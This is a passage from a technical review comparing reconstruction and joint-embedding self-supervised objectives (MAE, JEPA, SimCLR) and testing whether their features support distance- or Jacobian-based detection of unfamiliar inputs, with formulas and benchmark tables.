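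To compare the objectives more generally, Van Assel and colleagues assume that some directions of the input matter for later tasks and that the rest contain only irrelevant Gaussian noise. Augmentation adds two kinds of noise. One is generic, with variance $\theta_i$ in direction $i$. The other copies the irrelevant noise, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ that measures how well the augmentation matches what the encoder should ignore.

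Let $s_j$ be the variance of important direction $j$, and $g_i$ the variance of irrelevant direction $i$. With unlimited data, an encoder with one output per important direction keeps exactly the important ones if, for every irrelevant direction $i$,

$$\text{reconstruction: } \alpha^2 > \frac{g_i}{\eta^2} - \frac{\theta_i}{g_i} - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \alpha^2 > \frac{1}{\delta} - \frac{\theta_i}{g_i} - 1$$

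Here $\eta^2$ is the lowest reconstruction score among the important directions, and $\delta$ is their lowest joint-embedding score, both computed with the generic noise alone. The requirements differ only in their leading terms, and only the reconstruction term grows with the variance of the irrelevant direction. Joint embedding therefore needs a less closely matched augmentation when every $g_i$ is greater than $\eta^2/\delta$, and reconstruction does when every $g_i$ is smaller.

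If a single important direction has the lowest score on both measures, $\eta^2/\delta$ is its variance. The choice then depends on whether the irrelevant properties vary more than the weakest important one. Suppose species and background are important, tint is irrelevant, and there is no generic noise. Tint has variance 2 and species has variance 1, so joint embedding has the advantage. If tint had variance 0.5, an autoencoder would drop it without any augmentation, while joint embedding would still need a little recolouring.

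More unlabelled data cannot make up for a poorly matched augmentation under either objective. Van Assel and colleagues prove that supervised training doesn't have this limitation, because the model eventually learns from the labels which directions are irrelevant.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that adding Gaussian noise to an autoencoder's input cannot improve its features for any supervised task. This is consistent with the results above because their noise has the same variance in every direction. When $a$ is the same for all properties, the property with the larger $s$ always has the higher reconstruction score, so the noise doesn't change which properties the encoder keeps. Noise can only help if it affects some properties more than others. With equal noise, the joint-embedding score also increases with variance, and both encoders keep background and tint.

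#### Experiments

Van Assel and colleagues tested linear networks on handwritten digits with weak or strong synthetic noise added. The strong noise had 1,000 times the maximum variance of the weak noise. Reconstruction worked well with any augmentation when the noise was weak, but it needed a closely matched augmentation when the noise was strong. Joint embedding needed some match in both cases and was less sensitive to the strength of the noise.

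They also compared trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with corrupted images. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers at the mildest and the most severe level of each corruption:

| Corruption | BYOL | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 66.7% → 58.7% | 68.7% → 60.2% | 64.9% → 46.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 67.2% → 56.4% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 61.6% → 44.8% |
| Zoom blur | 70.1% → 63.8% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 64.1% → 51.3% |

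MAE lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. This agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the methods also use different augmentations and BYOL ran on a different type of network. MAE's larger drop may not be a disadvantage for uncertainty estimation. If accuracy fell because the features moved when the image became noisy, a distance-based check might detect the noise. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the features moved in this way or simply became less informative.

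### Predictability in JEPA training

A masked method has to predict the hidden part of an image from the visible part, so the reliability of the visible information matters. Littwin and colleagues studied this in deep linear networks. Let $x_i$ be the value of a property in the visible part and $y_i$ its value in the hidden part. Two numbers describe the property:

$$\lambda_i = \mathbb{E}[x_i y_i], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]}$$

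The covariance $\lambda_i$ is large if the property varies strongly and appears in both parts. The regression coefficient $\rho_i$ is the slope of the best linear prediction of $y_i$ from $x_i$, and noise in the visible part lowers it.

Let $w$ be the factor by which an encoder with $L$ layers scales the property. For specially chosen small initial weights, Littwin and colleagues prove that

$$\text{JEPA: } \frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda\Big(w^{3-1/L} - \frac{w^3}{\rho}\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{MAE: } \frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda\Big(w^{2-1/L} - \frac{w^3}{\rho}\Big)$$

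Here MAE means any model that predicts the hidden part of the input directly, and JEPA means any model that predicts the hidden part's representation, with a stop-gradient on the target. Their equations differ in only one exponent, but the final values of $w$ are very different, $\rho^L$ for JEPA and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for MAE.

Suppose noise in the visible part of a bird photograph has variance 1/9 for species and 2 for tint. Then $\rho$ is 0.9 for species and 0.5 for tint, and training ends with these factors:

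| Property | JEPA, one layer | JEPA, five layers | MAE, one layer | MAE, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Tint | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The five-layer JEPA encoder represents tint at about a nineteenth of the scale it uses for species, so tint has almost no effect on distances even though the encoder still retains it. The MAE encoder represents the two at similar scales. In very deep JEPA encoders, only the property with the highest $\rho$ keeps a noticeable scale, which would be a severe dimensional collapse.

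The objective can also affect the order in which a network learns properties of the data. Littwin and colleagues trained five-layer networks on data in which properties with higher covariance had lower $\rho$. The MAE learned the properties with the highest covariance first, while the JEPA learned those with the highest $\rho$ first.

Their formulas suggest that this reversal needs fairly special conditions. With five layers and an initial $w$ of $10^{-5}$, a JEPA takes about 13% longer to learn a property with $\rho = 0.5$ than one with $\rho = 0.9$ and the same covariance. In the bird example, tint has twice the covariance of species, so even the JEPA would learn tint first. The order would reverse only if the covariances were similar or the initial weights were larger. The effect on final scale is much stronger than on order.

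The theory also assumes that the same directions describe both the variation within the visible part and its covariance with the hidden part. Littwin and colleagues expect real data to deviate significantly from this assumption. Later work builds on the analysis without removing all these limits. *CaMBRAIN* (2026) applies the analysis to recordings of brain activity but notes that it is not a theorem about the paper's own encoder. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) adds a separate target encoder whose weights are a moving average of the main encoder's, as in many practical JEPAs, but its networks are still linear.

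Littwin and colleagues suggest that JEPAs may learn features related to meaning because they favor predictable, low-noise properties. They add that this preference may also make JEPAs vulnerable to spurious or slowly changing properties. For example, a static video background is easy to predict from one frame to the next, whether or not it is useful.

### Masked autoencoders

Masking changes which information an autoencoder has to keep. The decoder must fill in patches that the encoder never received, so information about the visible patches lowers the loss only if it helps to predict the hidden ones. Camera sensor noise is independent across patches, so a masked autoencoder gains nothing by keeping it, however much it varies. An autoencoder without masks would have to keep it to reconstruct the image accurately. Masked training does favour keeping a tint that covers the whole photograph,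 because the tint of the visible patches helps to predict the hidden ones, unless the training also recolours the images. In this respect, a JEPA that uses only masking is closer to MAE than to SimCLR, which does recolour them.

*How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) reports that removing the masks from MAE lowered its linear-classifier accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet subset from 61.2% to 17.4%. In a linear analysis, Balestriero and LeCun also found that masking can better align reconstruction with classification. But the best patch size varied between datasets, and most forms of masking worsened the alignment on simple images of Arabic digits, where the two tasks were already well aligned.

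#### A hidden form of alignment

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by linking it to contrastive learning. Suppose the same hidden patch, such as one showing a wing, could complete the visible patches of two different bird photographs. The network has to produce that wing from either set of visible patches, so training pulls its outputs for the two sets together. The two sets act like a positive pair in a contrastive method, although no one explicitly pairs them.

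Formally, let $h(x_1)$ be the decoder's output for the visible patches $x_1$, and let $x_1^+$ be another set of visible patches that shares a hidden target with $x_1$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MAE}} \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)^\top h(x_1^+)\big] - \varepsilon + \text{constant}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error that the same kind of network would make at plain autoencoding. A low reconstruction loss is therefore possible only if the outputs for such pairs are similar. The bound applies to the decoder's outputs, and extending it to the representations requires a bi-Lipschitz decoder. Two photographs also almost never share exactly the same hidden patch, so in practice the effect depends on the network treating similar patches alike.

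The explanation does fit the high proportion of patches that MAE hides, usually 75%. Hiding more patches makes photographs of the same class look more alike, but hiding too many also makes different classes look alike. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the distance between images of the same class, relative to the distance between classes, was lowest with 70% of patches hidden.

If this account is right, masked autoencoders also learn to ignore some differences between inputs. For example, the encoder can drop an unusual mark on one visible patch without raising the loss if the mark doesn't help predict the rest of the photograph.

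#### Collapse and its remedy

Complete collapse is not a danger for MAE. If every image had the same representation, the decoder could do no better than predict the average hidden patch, and the loss would be at least the variance of those patches. In the bird example, a constant encoder would have a reconstruction error of 1 + 4 + 2 = 7.

Dimensional collapse can still occur. Zhang and colleagues found that the effective rank of MAE's features, measured on the 100-class subset, fell steadily during training. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that MAE had a much lower effective rank than SimCLR. However, MAE had a higher local dimension than SimCLR, so its lower effective rank does not necessarily mean that it keeps less information.

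The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, U-MAE, adds a uniformity term to the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{U\text{-}MAE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MAE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_1)^\top f(x_1^-))^2\big]$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x_1^-$ is the visible part of an independently drawn image, and $\lambda$ is now the weight of the added term. For vectors of length 1 that spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, the expectation equals $1/r$, so the term rewards using more dimensions. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the effective rank rose considerably. The table compares accuracy with a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and accuracy after fine-tuning:

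| Dataset and network | Linear, MAE | Linear, U-MAE | Fine-tuned, MAE | Fine-tuned, U-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Base | 61.7% | 70.2% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet subset, ViT-Base | 61.2% | 67.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet subset, ViT-Large | 64.4% | 72.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 55.4% | 58.5% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-Large | 62.2% | 65.8% | 83.3% | 83.2% |

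The same term raised the linear accuracy of SimMIM, another masked method, from 54.3% to 61.1%. But too large a weight on the term, $\lambda = 0.1$, reduced U-MAE's linear accuracy on the ImageNet subset to 45.1%, well below that of plain MAE. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to training that put too little emphasis on reconstruction.

### Information that is present and information a probe can read

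U-MAE improved linear accuracy by 3 to 9 points but hardly changed fine-tuned accuracy. One explanation is that plain MAE features already contain information about object class, but in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

For example, suppose species and background are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An encoder outputs the background and the product of species and background. Neither output is correlated with species, so a linear probe does no better than guessing. But multiplying the two outputs gives the species exactly, so a nonlinear probe can recover it. A poor linear score therefore does not prove that an encoder has dropped a property.

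Fine-tuning accuracy is also an unreliable measure of what pretraining kept, because fine-tuning changes the encoder. A network that scores well may have learned the necessary features from the labels instead of keeping them from pretraining. Either could explain the gap between MAE's ImageNet accuracy of 62.2% with a linear probe and 83.3% after fine-tuning. A nonlinear probe on the frozen encoder is a better test of what pretraining left in the features, though its result still depends on the probe's size and training data.

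Balestriero and LeCun used both kinds of probe on their pair of autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The network trained with a classifier did much better than the one trained without, even with a nonlinear probe. The weaker features were therefore not just a rearranged version of the better ones, or at least not one that the probe could undo.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) tested several encoders on ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations of how ImageNet photographs vary. Nonlinear probes improved on linear ones by only 0.01 to 0.03 for every encoder. According to the paper, noise in the annotations limits how much any probe could improve, and the result supports no claim about differences between the models. For the encoders compared with LeJEPA, the test also used only the 64 directions of greatest variance out of 768, so neither kind of probe could detect information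 stored in the remaining directions.

### Recent comparisons and combined objectives

Which objective does better still depends on the data and the test. *SiamJEPA* reports that a JEPA with two encoders in place of one reached higher linear accuracy on ImageNet than MAE, with less training. On brain scans, the result went the other way. *Stochastic Optimal Control for Continuous-Time fMRI Representation Learning* (2025) combined both objectives and varied the weight of the JEPA term. The table shows how well the features predicted a person's age:

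| Objective | Mean squared error | Correlation with true age |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA only | 0.719 ± 0.040 | 0.521 ± 0.036 |
| MAE only | 0.480 ± 0.010 | 0.717 ± 0.006 |
| MAE with JEPA weight 0.03 | 0.466 ± 0.025 | 0.738 ± 0.014 |
| MAE with JEPA weight 0.1 | 0.663 ± 0.027 | 0.572 ± 0.028 |

The best mixture's improvement in error lies within the stated uncertainty, although the paper describes it as a clear synergy. The harm from too large a JEPA weight is much clearer. Since brain scans are noisy, this result is hard to reconcile with the simple rule that joint embedding is preferable when irrelevant variation is strong. It would be consistent with the linear theory of Van Assel and colleagues if the augmentation matched the noise poorly, or if age affected the scans in directions of high variance, but the experiment tests neither possibility.

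Researchers can also add reconstruction to a joint-embedding method. Wang and colleagues, for example, improved SimCLR's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by adding a decoder. The reconstruction loss supplies a target that the encoder cannot change, which a joint-embedding objective lacks.

*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* proves a version of this for a JEPA that also predicts a chosen quantity from its representation. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one outcome. If both losses reach zero, any two observations that differ in the chosen quantity, or in how they respond to actions, must have different representations.

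The choice of quantity therefore determines which differences between inputs the representation must preserve. If the quantity is the species of a bird, two photographs that differ only in tint may share a representation. If it is the whole input, as in reconstruction, any two different photographs must have different representations, but the theorem does not guarantee that these representations are far apart.

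## Whether kept information shows up as distance

Two photographs can have different representations that lie very close together. Distance-based uncertainty works only if unfamiliar inputs are farther from the training data than ordinary ones, and the third step of the argument for pretraining without labels assumes that they are.

### Same information, different distances

An invertible map keeps all the information in its input but can change distances almost arbitrarily. The encoder that outputs species, background divided by 100, and tint is an example. By Liu and colleagues' definition of distance, a photograph with a background of 10 and average species and tint is 3.01 from the training data in these features, while a typical training photograph is at 6.00. The background would have to reach about 173, or 87 standard deviations, for the photograph to be farther away than a typical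 one.

This problem arises because the outputs shrink unevenly. Dividing all three by 100 would not change how the distances compare. In their work on distance-aware representations, Zhang and colleagues argue that limiting how much an encoder's outputs can change for a given change in input makes feature collapse worse, because the outputs then concentrate around their mean. But if all the outputs shrink by the same factor, unfamiliar inputs stand out as much as before, unless the detector uses a fixed length scale.

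### Rescaling by the covariance

Mahalanobis distance corrects for uneven scales. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$, and $\bar h$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the training features, then

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\bar h)^\top C^{-1}\,(h(x)-\bar h)}$$

Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation along each eigenvector of the covariance matrix $C$ by the standard deviation along that eigenvector, so it equals Euclidean distance after whitening. This undoes the shrinking of the background, and the unfamiliar photograph is again 5 standard deviations from the mean.

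If the encoder had dropped information about the background, no rescaling could recover it. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $C$ makes $C^{-1}$ computable even when an output never varies, but it doesn't restore that information.

Rescaling also magnifies noise. Suppose a representation has 2,048 outputs, three of which carry the bird properties while the other 2,045 carry faint independent noise. After rescaling, every output counts equally. The squared distance averages 2,048 for an ordinary photograph, with a standard deviation of 64, and 2,070 for the photograph with the odd background. The photograph with the odd background would score higher than an ordinary one only about 60% of the time. If only the three informative outputs were used, it would almost always score higher.

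Estimating the covariance adds another error because the estimate fits the training sample too closely. With 4,096 training photographs and 2,048 outputs, the squared distance of ordinary new photographs averages about twice that of the training photographs.

Rescaling also cannot undo every invertible map. If the encoder turns a background value $b$ into $b/(1+|b|)$, the original value is still recoverable, but a background of 10 becomes 0.91, only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. Even an arbitrarily large background would stay within 1.8 standard deviations of the mean.

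Linear distortions are easier to handle. If the features are an invertible linear function of the underlying properties, Mahalanobis distance is the same in both. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves that, under certain conditions, LeJEPA recovers the properties up to such a function. Its features then also keep a usable distance.

### Distances for the bird photographs

The table shows how far the features move when one property of a photograph changes by 10. Each encoder outputs the properties it keeps at their original scale, except in the last row. Infrared is a fourth property that was zero in every training photograph, and none of these encoders uses it. For comparison, the right-hand column gives the root-mean-square distance between two training photographs.

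| Encoder keeps | Species | Background | Tint | Infrared | Two training photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Species and background | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Background and tint | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 |
| All three, background at one hundredth | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 2.4 |

A classifier needs only the encoder in the top row. Joint-embedding training with strong recolouring produces an encoder that keeps species and background, while a two-number linear autoencoder trained without augmentation keeps background and tint. The joint-embedding encoder detects a strange species but not a strange tint, and the autoencoder does the opposite, so neither is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs in general. Using both would cover species, background and tint, but an infrared photograph would still look ordinary to them.

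### A property that never varied

In a linear encoder, the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input. The infrared input was always zero, so its weights never received a gradient, whichever loss was used. Without weight decay, they would keep their random starting values. The infrared column contains zeros on the assumption that weight decay has shrunk these weights to zero.

The same is true of reconstruction training. The decoder learns to output zero for infrared because infrared was always zero in training. For a photograph with an infrared value of 10, the squared reconstruction error would rise by 100, so users could detect the photograph from its error even though its features look ordinary. But users usually discard the decoder after pretraining.

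If some of the starting weights survive, an infrared photograph moves the features slightly, in a roughly random direction. Dimensional collapse can make this movement easier to detect. When the training features occupy only 3 of 2,048 directions, nearly all of the movement falls in the other 2,045, where the training variance is close to zero. If the standard deviation there is 0.0001, a movement of 0.001 is 10 standard deviations. But Mahalanobis distance magnifies numerical noise in the same way as real novelty, and the training data cannot be used to tell which of them caused a small movement.

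A real network has no separate infrared input. Leaves look bright in infrared photographs, so the change to infrared could affect features that the encoder learned for backgrounds and move the photograph far from the training data, or it could place the photograph among ordinary photographs of snow. Training does not control which happens.

### When the features fill the space

Contrastive losses reward embeddings that spread evenly over the sphere. In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that this makes outliers harder to detect when the detector is trained only on normal examples. They point out that if those examples cover the whole sphere, any outlier is near one of them.

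In high dimensions, even the nearest embedding can be far away. If a million embeddings lie uniformly at random on the sphere in 128 dimensions, the closest one to any given point is typically about 66 degrees away. By symmetry, this is as true for a new photograph of an ordinary bird as for an unfamiliar kind of image, so in this case we can't use distance to tell whether an input is familiar.

With a Gaussian target, unfamiliar inputs could also have unusually long or short embeddings. In 256 dimensions with variance 1 each, training embeddings have lengths close to 16, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. However, the target applies only to training inputs, so unfamiliar inputs need not have unusual lengths.

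#### Do real features fill it?

Sohn and colleagues tested the argument by training networks on one CIFAR-10 class at a time. Larger batches made the embeddings more uniform, and a detector that used nearly uniform embeddings did only slightly better than chance. Detectors that used the representations of contrastively trained networks reached an average AUROC of 0.89. Uniformity is therefore a problem for embeddings, but it affects the representations, which people use after pretraining, much less.

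Sohn and colleagues also changed the training to leave more of the sphere empty. They treated rotated copies of an image as different images, so the loss pushes upright and rotated photographs apart. The upright photographs then share the sphere with the rotated ones and may occupy a more compact region, which makes outliers easier to separate.

The low local dimension that Huang and colleagues measured for SimCLR's representations also suggests that trained features leave most of the space unused.

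Empty space helps only if the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs there. The encoder that turns tint into 128 sines and cosines leaves almost the whole sphere empty, but it can output only points on one curve. It would therefore place a photograph with a background of 10 or an infrared photograph among the training photographs.

### Reading density from the encoder's slope

*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around the uniformity problem. If training makes the embeddings uniform, the encoder must have stretched the crowded parts of the input space and compressed the sparse ones. So the amount of stretching at an input should reveal how common such inputs were in training, even though the positions of the embeddings do not.

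#### The one-dimensional case

Suppose background is the only property, with density $p_X$, and the encoder is an increasing function $f$. A short interval of backgrounds of length $dx$ contains a share $p_X(x)\,dx$ of the photographs. The encoder maps it to an interval of length $f'(x)\,dx$ with the same share, so the density of the features is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)}$$

If the features are uniform, the left side is constant, and the slope $f'(x)$ must be proportional to $p_X(x)$.

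For normally distributed backgrounds with variance 4, the encoder that makes the features uniform between 0 and 1 is the cumulative distribution function. The table compares how far a photograph's feature lies from that of an average photograph with the logarithm of the slope:

| Background | Distance from the average photograph | Log of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 0.34 | −2.1 |
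| 4 | 0.48 | −3.6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −14.1 |

A background of 10 is barely farther from the average than a background of 4, because the encoder compresses the sparse region between them. The encoder is still invertible in principle, and the slope clearly identifies the photograph with a background of 10 as the most unusual, though its distance from the average hardly shows this.

#### From slope to JEPA-SCORE

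With many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian $J_f(x)$ replaces the slope. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its singular values $\sigma_k$ give the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes along perpendicular directions. Their product is the factor by which it changes volume. Several inputs may share one embedding, so the general formula adds up their contributions:

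$$p_Z(f(x)) = \int_{\{u:\, f(u)=f(x)\}} \frac{p_X(u)}{\prod_k \sigma_k(J_f(u))}\; du$$

If the encoder is one-to-one on the data, only $x$ itself contributes. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \sum_k \log \sigma_k(J_f(x))$$

Balestriero and colleagues treat $\log p_Z$ as constant because isotropic Gaussian vectors in many dimensions have nearly the same length, so their distribution is close to uniform on a sphere. They call the remaining sum JEPA-SCORE, using "JEPA" for joint-embedding methods in general.

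That approximation is risky for outliers. For Gaussian embeddings in $K$ dimensions, $\log p_Z$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 8 in 128 dimensions and grows with $K$. Suppose the bird properties are normally distributed and the encoder divides each by its standard deviation. The features are then exactly Gaussian, but the Jacobian is the same everywhere. The photograph with a background of 10 therefore gets the same JEPA-SCORE as an average photograph, although its distance of five standard deviations identifies it as an outlier. Including $\log p_Z$ covers cases like this one, where distance can work, as well as those where JEPA-SCORE is useful because the encoder had to distort the input space to make the features Gaussian.

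The term may still matter little in practice. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) splits the density from Glow, an invertible image generator, into $\log p_Z$ and a Jacobian part. On CIFAR-10, ranking images by the Jacobian part alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by the full density (rank correlation 0.9975). The correlation for $\log p_Z$ alone was 0.588.

#### Inputs that share an embedding

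A joint-embedding loss encourages different views of an image to share an embedding, and when they do, the formula fixes only the sum of their contributions. Each contribution is the view's density divided by the encoder's volume factor. For example, suppose red and green versions of a photograph share an embedding and have densities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the volume factor is 1 for both, they contribute 0.9 and 0.1. If it is 1.8 for red and 0.2 for green, they contribute 0.5 each. Both encoders satisfy the requirement because the contributions add up to 1, but only with the second can it be seen from the scores that green is rarer.

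Balestriero and colleagues therefore apply their theorem to the original images before augmentation. At the minimum of the loss, an original's density is inversely proportional to the average of $1/\prod_k \sigma_k$ over its views. The theorem gives no guarantee for a property that augmentation changes, so JEPA-SCORE, like distance, can fail to detect an unusual tint.

### Evidence for compression

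Balestriero and colleagues tested JEPA-SCORE on synthetic data drawn from mixtures of Gaussians, where they knew the true density. The score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 across data sets with 64 to 512 dimensions.

Biological data test the compression more directly. In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) trained encoders on the gene activity of single cells using SIGReg, Balestriero and LeCun's loss for Gaussian embeddings. Between 1% and 10% of the cells had been exposed to an immune signalling protein, but these cells were not labelled in training. For three of the four combinations of protein and cell type, both nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance in the embeddings did worse than chance at finding the exposed cells. In one case with 1% exposed cells, both had an AUROC of 0.27, compared with 0.84 for JEPA-SCORE. Nearest-neighbour distance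 after a simple PCA of the same kind of data reached 0.86, so the trained embedding had reversed a distance signal present in the input.

If the embeddings were perfectly uniform, distance would score 0.5, which is chance. A score of 0.27 means the encoder packed the rare cells more tightly than uniformity requires. Karin and colleagues suggest that SIGReg constrains rare groups only weakly because it averages over the batch, so a group that makes up 1% of the cells has about 1% of the influence. The same Jacobian score stayed near chance when they computed it on an encoder trained by reconstruction, so JEPA-SCORE cannot be assumed to work for every pretrained encoder.

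#### Rare or merely complicated?

A low density score may reflect a complicated image instead of a rare one. Lu and colleagues used Jacobians to rank CIFAR-10 images by density under I-JEPA, and the ranking correlated at 0.58 with how well the images compress as JPEG files. DINOv2 did not show this pattern on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to enlarging such small images for a high-resolution network. On ImageNet, both encoders tended to rank simple images higher.

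They also retrained three generative models on only the most complex tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. The models still gave simple images the highest density, although their training data included few or none. Lu and colleagues did not repeat this with I-JEPA or DINOv2, so it is unclear how far the result applies to self-supervised encoders.

Balestriero and colleagues found that within ImageNet's bird classes, images of flying birds had high scores and images of seated birds had low ones. They interpret the scores as probabilities, but a flying bird often has plain sky behind it, so the simplicity of the image could also explain the difference. Simplicity cannot explain all their results, because handwritten digits are very simple images and scored lower than ImageNet photographs.

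Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, looked at the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest JEPA-SCORE under DINOv2. Of these, 60% were birds and 24% were aircraft, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. Park and Um believe such images are rare in DINOv2's pretraining data. This is plausible, but the ranking alone does not establish it.

The score also requires a lot of computation. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph and a representation of 2,048 numbers, the Jacobian has about 308 million entries. Park and Um approximate the score with roughly the ten largest singular values, which was enough to generate unusual images. But the approximation leaves out the directions that the encoder compresses most.

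### Inputs outside the training distribution

The derivation covers inputs that are rare in the training distribution, but not inputs that lie outside it. Training makes the embeddings of the training data uniform or Gaussian, which constrains the Jacobian only where $p_X$ is positive. Elsewhere the encoder can stretch or compress distances without affecting the loss, so an image with zero probability under $p_X$ could get a high score.

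Galaxy images and handwritten digits scored lower than ImageNet photographs in Balestriero and colleagues' tests, so the score can fall for unfamiliar kinds of image. Karin and colleagues leave open how to interpret it for cells outside the range of the training data. It fails completely for the linear bird encoders because their Jacobian is the same for every input, so an infrared photograph gets the same JEPA-SCORE as an ordinary one.

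## Tests of self-supervised features on unfamiliar inputs

The last step in the argument for pretraining without labels is the claim that unfamiliar inputs will have features far from those of the training data. No training objective guarantees this, so it has to be tested by experiment. The results vary with the kind of unfamiliar input. The same frozen encoder can separate satellite images from images of house numbers almost perfectly, yet often fail to detect that a satellite image shows a new type of land.

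Most of these experiments report AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Some also report the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Random guessing gives 95%. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 25%.

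### Early results and the role of labels

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) made an early version of the argument in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A contrastive loss trains a network to tell each image from all the others, so they expected the network to keep features that are irrelevant to the labels. They trained networks with both a contrastive and a classification loss and fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class. The AUROC was 0.929 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 other classes, as the unfamiliar data. Both the training and the Gaussians used labels, so this result applies to adding a contrastive loss to a classifier rather than replacing the classifier.

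Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained without labels in *CSI*. Like Sohn and colleagues, they treated rotated copies of an image as different images during contrastive training. Their basic score multiplies an input's cosine similarity to its nearest training image by the length of the input's feature vector, so a short vector suggests an unfamiliar input. They trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, with the other nine as unfamiliar data, and reached an average AUROC of 0.943. This is good evidence that labels are not essential, but the training was designed for detection, so an encoder pretrained for general use may not do as well.

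Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the strongest claim for masked training in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection: Masked Image Modeling is All You Need*. They reported a gain of 5.7 percentage points over earlier methods when only one class was familiar. But they measured Mahalanobis distance only after fine-tuning the pretrained network on the labels of a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, so the gain came from masking and a great many labels together.

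### New domains and new classes

A frozen encoder gives a cleaner test, because labels from the familiar dataset can't change its features. *Domain Feature Collapse* includes such a test, using a small DINOv2 model and 11 datasets that each cover a single domain, such as satellite images, playing cards, leaf diseases or colon tissue. The researchers held out a random third of the classes in each dataset and repeated this with five random seeds. They scored images by the distance from their representations to their nearest neighbours among the remaining training images.

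They tested two kinds of unfamiliar image. One came from the held-out classes, so it belonged to the same domain as the training images. The other came from a different domain altogether, such as handwritten digits, textures or everyday photographs. Averaged over all the datasets except one of rocks, which the researchers treat as an outlier, the results were:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
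|---|---|---|
| Other domains | 0.996 | 0.9% |
| Held-out classes, same domain | 0.651 | 79.7% |

For a bird dataset, this would mean that the encoder detects a lorry easily but a new species poorly. The paper attributes this to a general-purpose encoder lacking the class-specific features of a narrow domain. The encoder may instead have those features, but at a scale too small to affect distance much. The distances alone can't distinguish these explanations.

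The success on other domains may partly reflect DINOv2's pretraining data. Handwritten digits are missing from the satellite dataset, but DINOv2 was pretrained on a huge collection of images that may well have included them, so it could have learned features that separate digits from satellite images. The researchers therefore also compared colon tissue with chest X-rays, two domains they consider new to DINOv2, and found a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of domains. The two also differ in colour and texture, which vary a great deal in ordinary photographs, so the comparison does not test a property that never varied in pretraining.

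#### Driving clips

*Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, 2026) found a similar contrast between domains and events within a domain in driving videos. The study used a frozen V-JEPA 2, a JEPA for video, to look for clips that a person should review, such as those showing reckless driving. It trained a small predictor on unlabelled clips from one dataset, nuScenes, to estimate the representation of a full clip from that of a partly masked one. The predictor's error is the novelty score.

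In the first benchmark, all 32 routine clips came from nuScenes, but 22 of the 32 review-worthy clips came from two other datasets. The novelty score reached an average precision of 0.89, against 0.50 for a random ranking. Average precision is high when the review-worthy clips are near the top of the ranking, and for a random ranking it roughly equals the share of clips that are review-worthy.

Most of this success came from recognising the dataset. The same score separated nuScenes from the other two datasets with an AUROC of 0.965. When Pavuluri and colleagues took all the clips from nuScenes, 20 review-worthy and 63 routine, the advantage almost vanished:

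| Score | Average precision | AUROC | Review-worthy clips in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.24 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| Prediction error | 0.29 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.30 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Classifier trained on labels | 0.50 | 0.66 | 6 |

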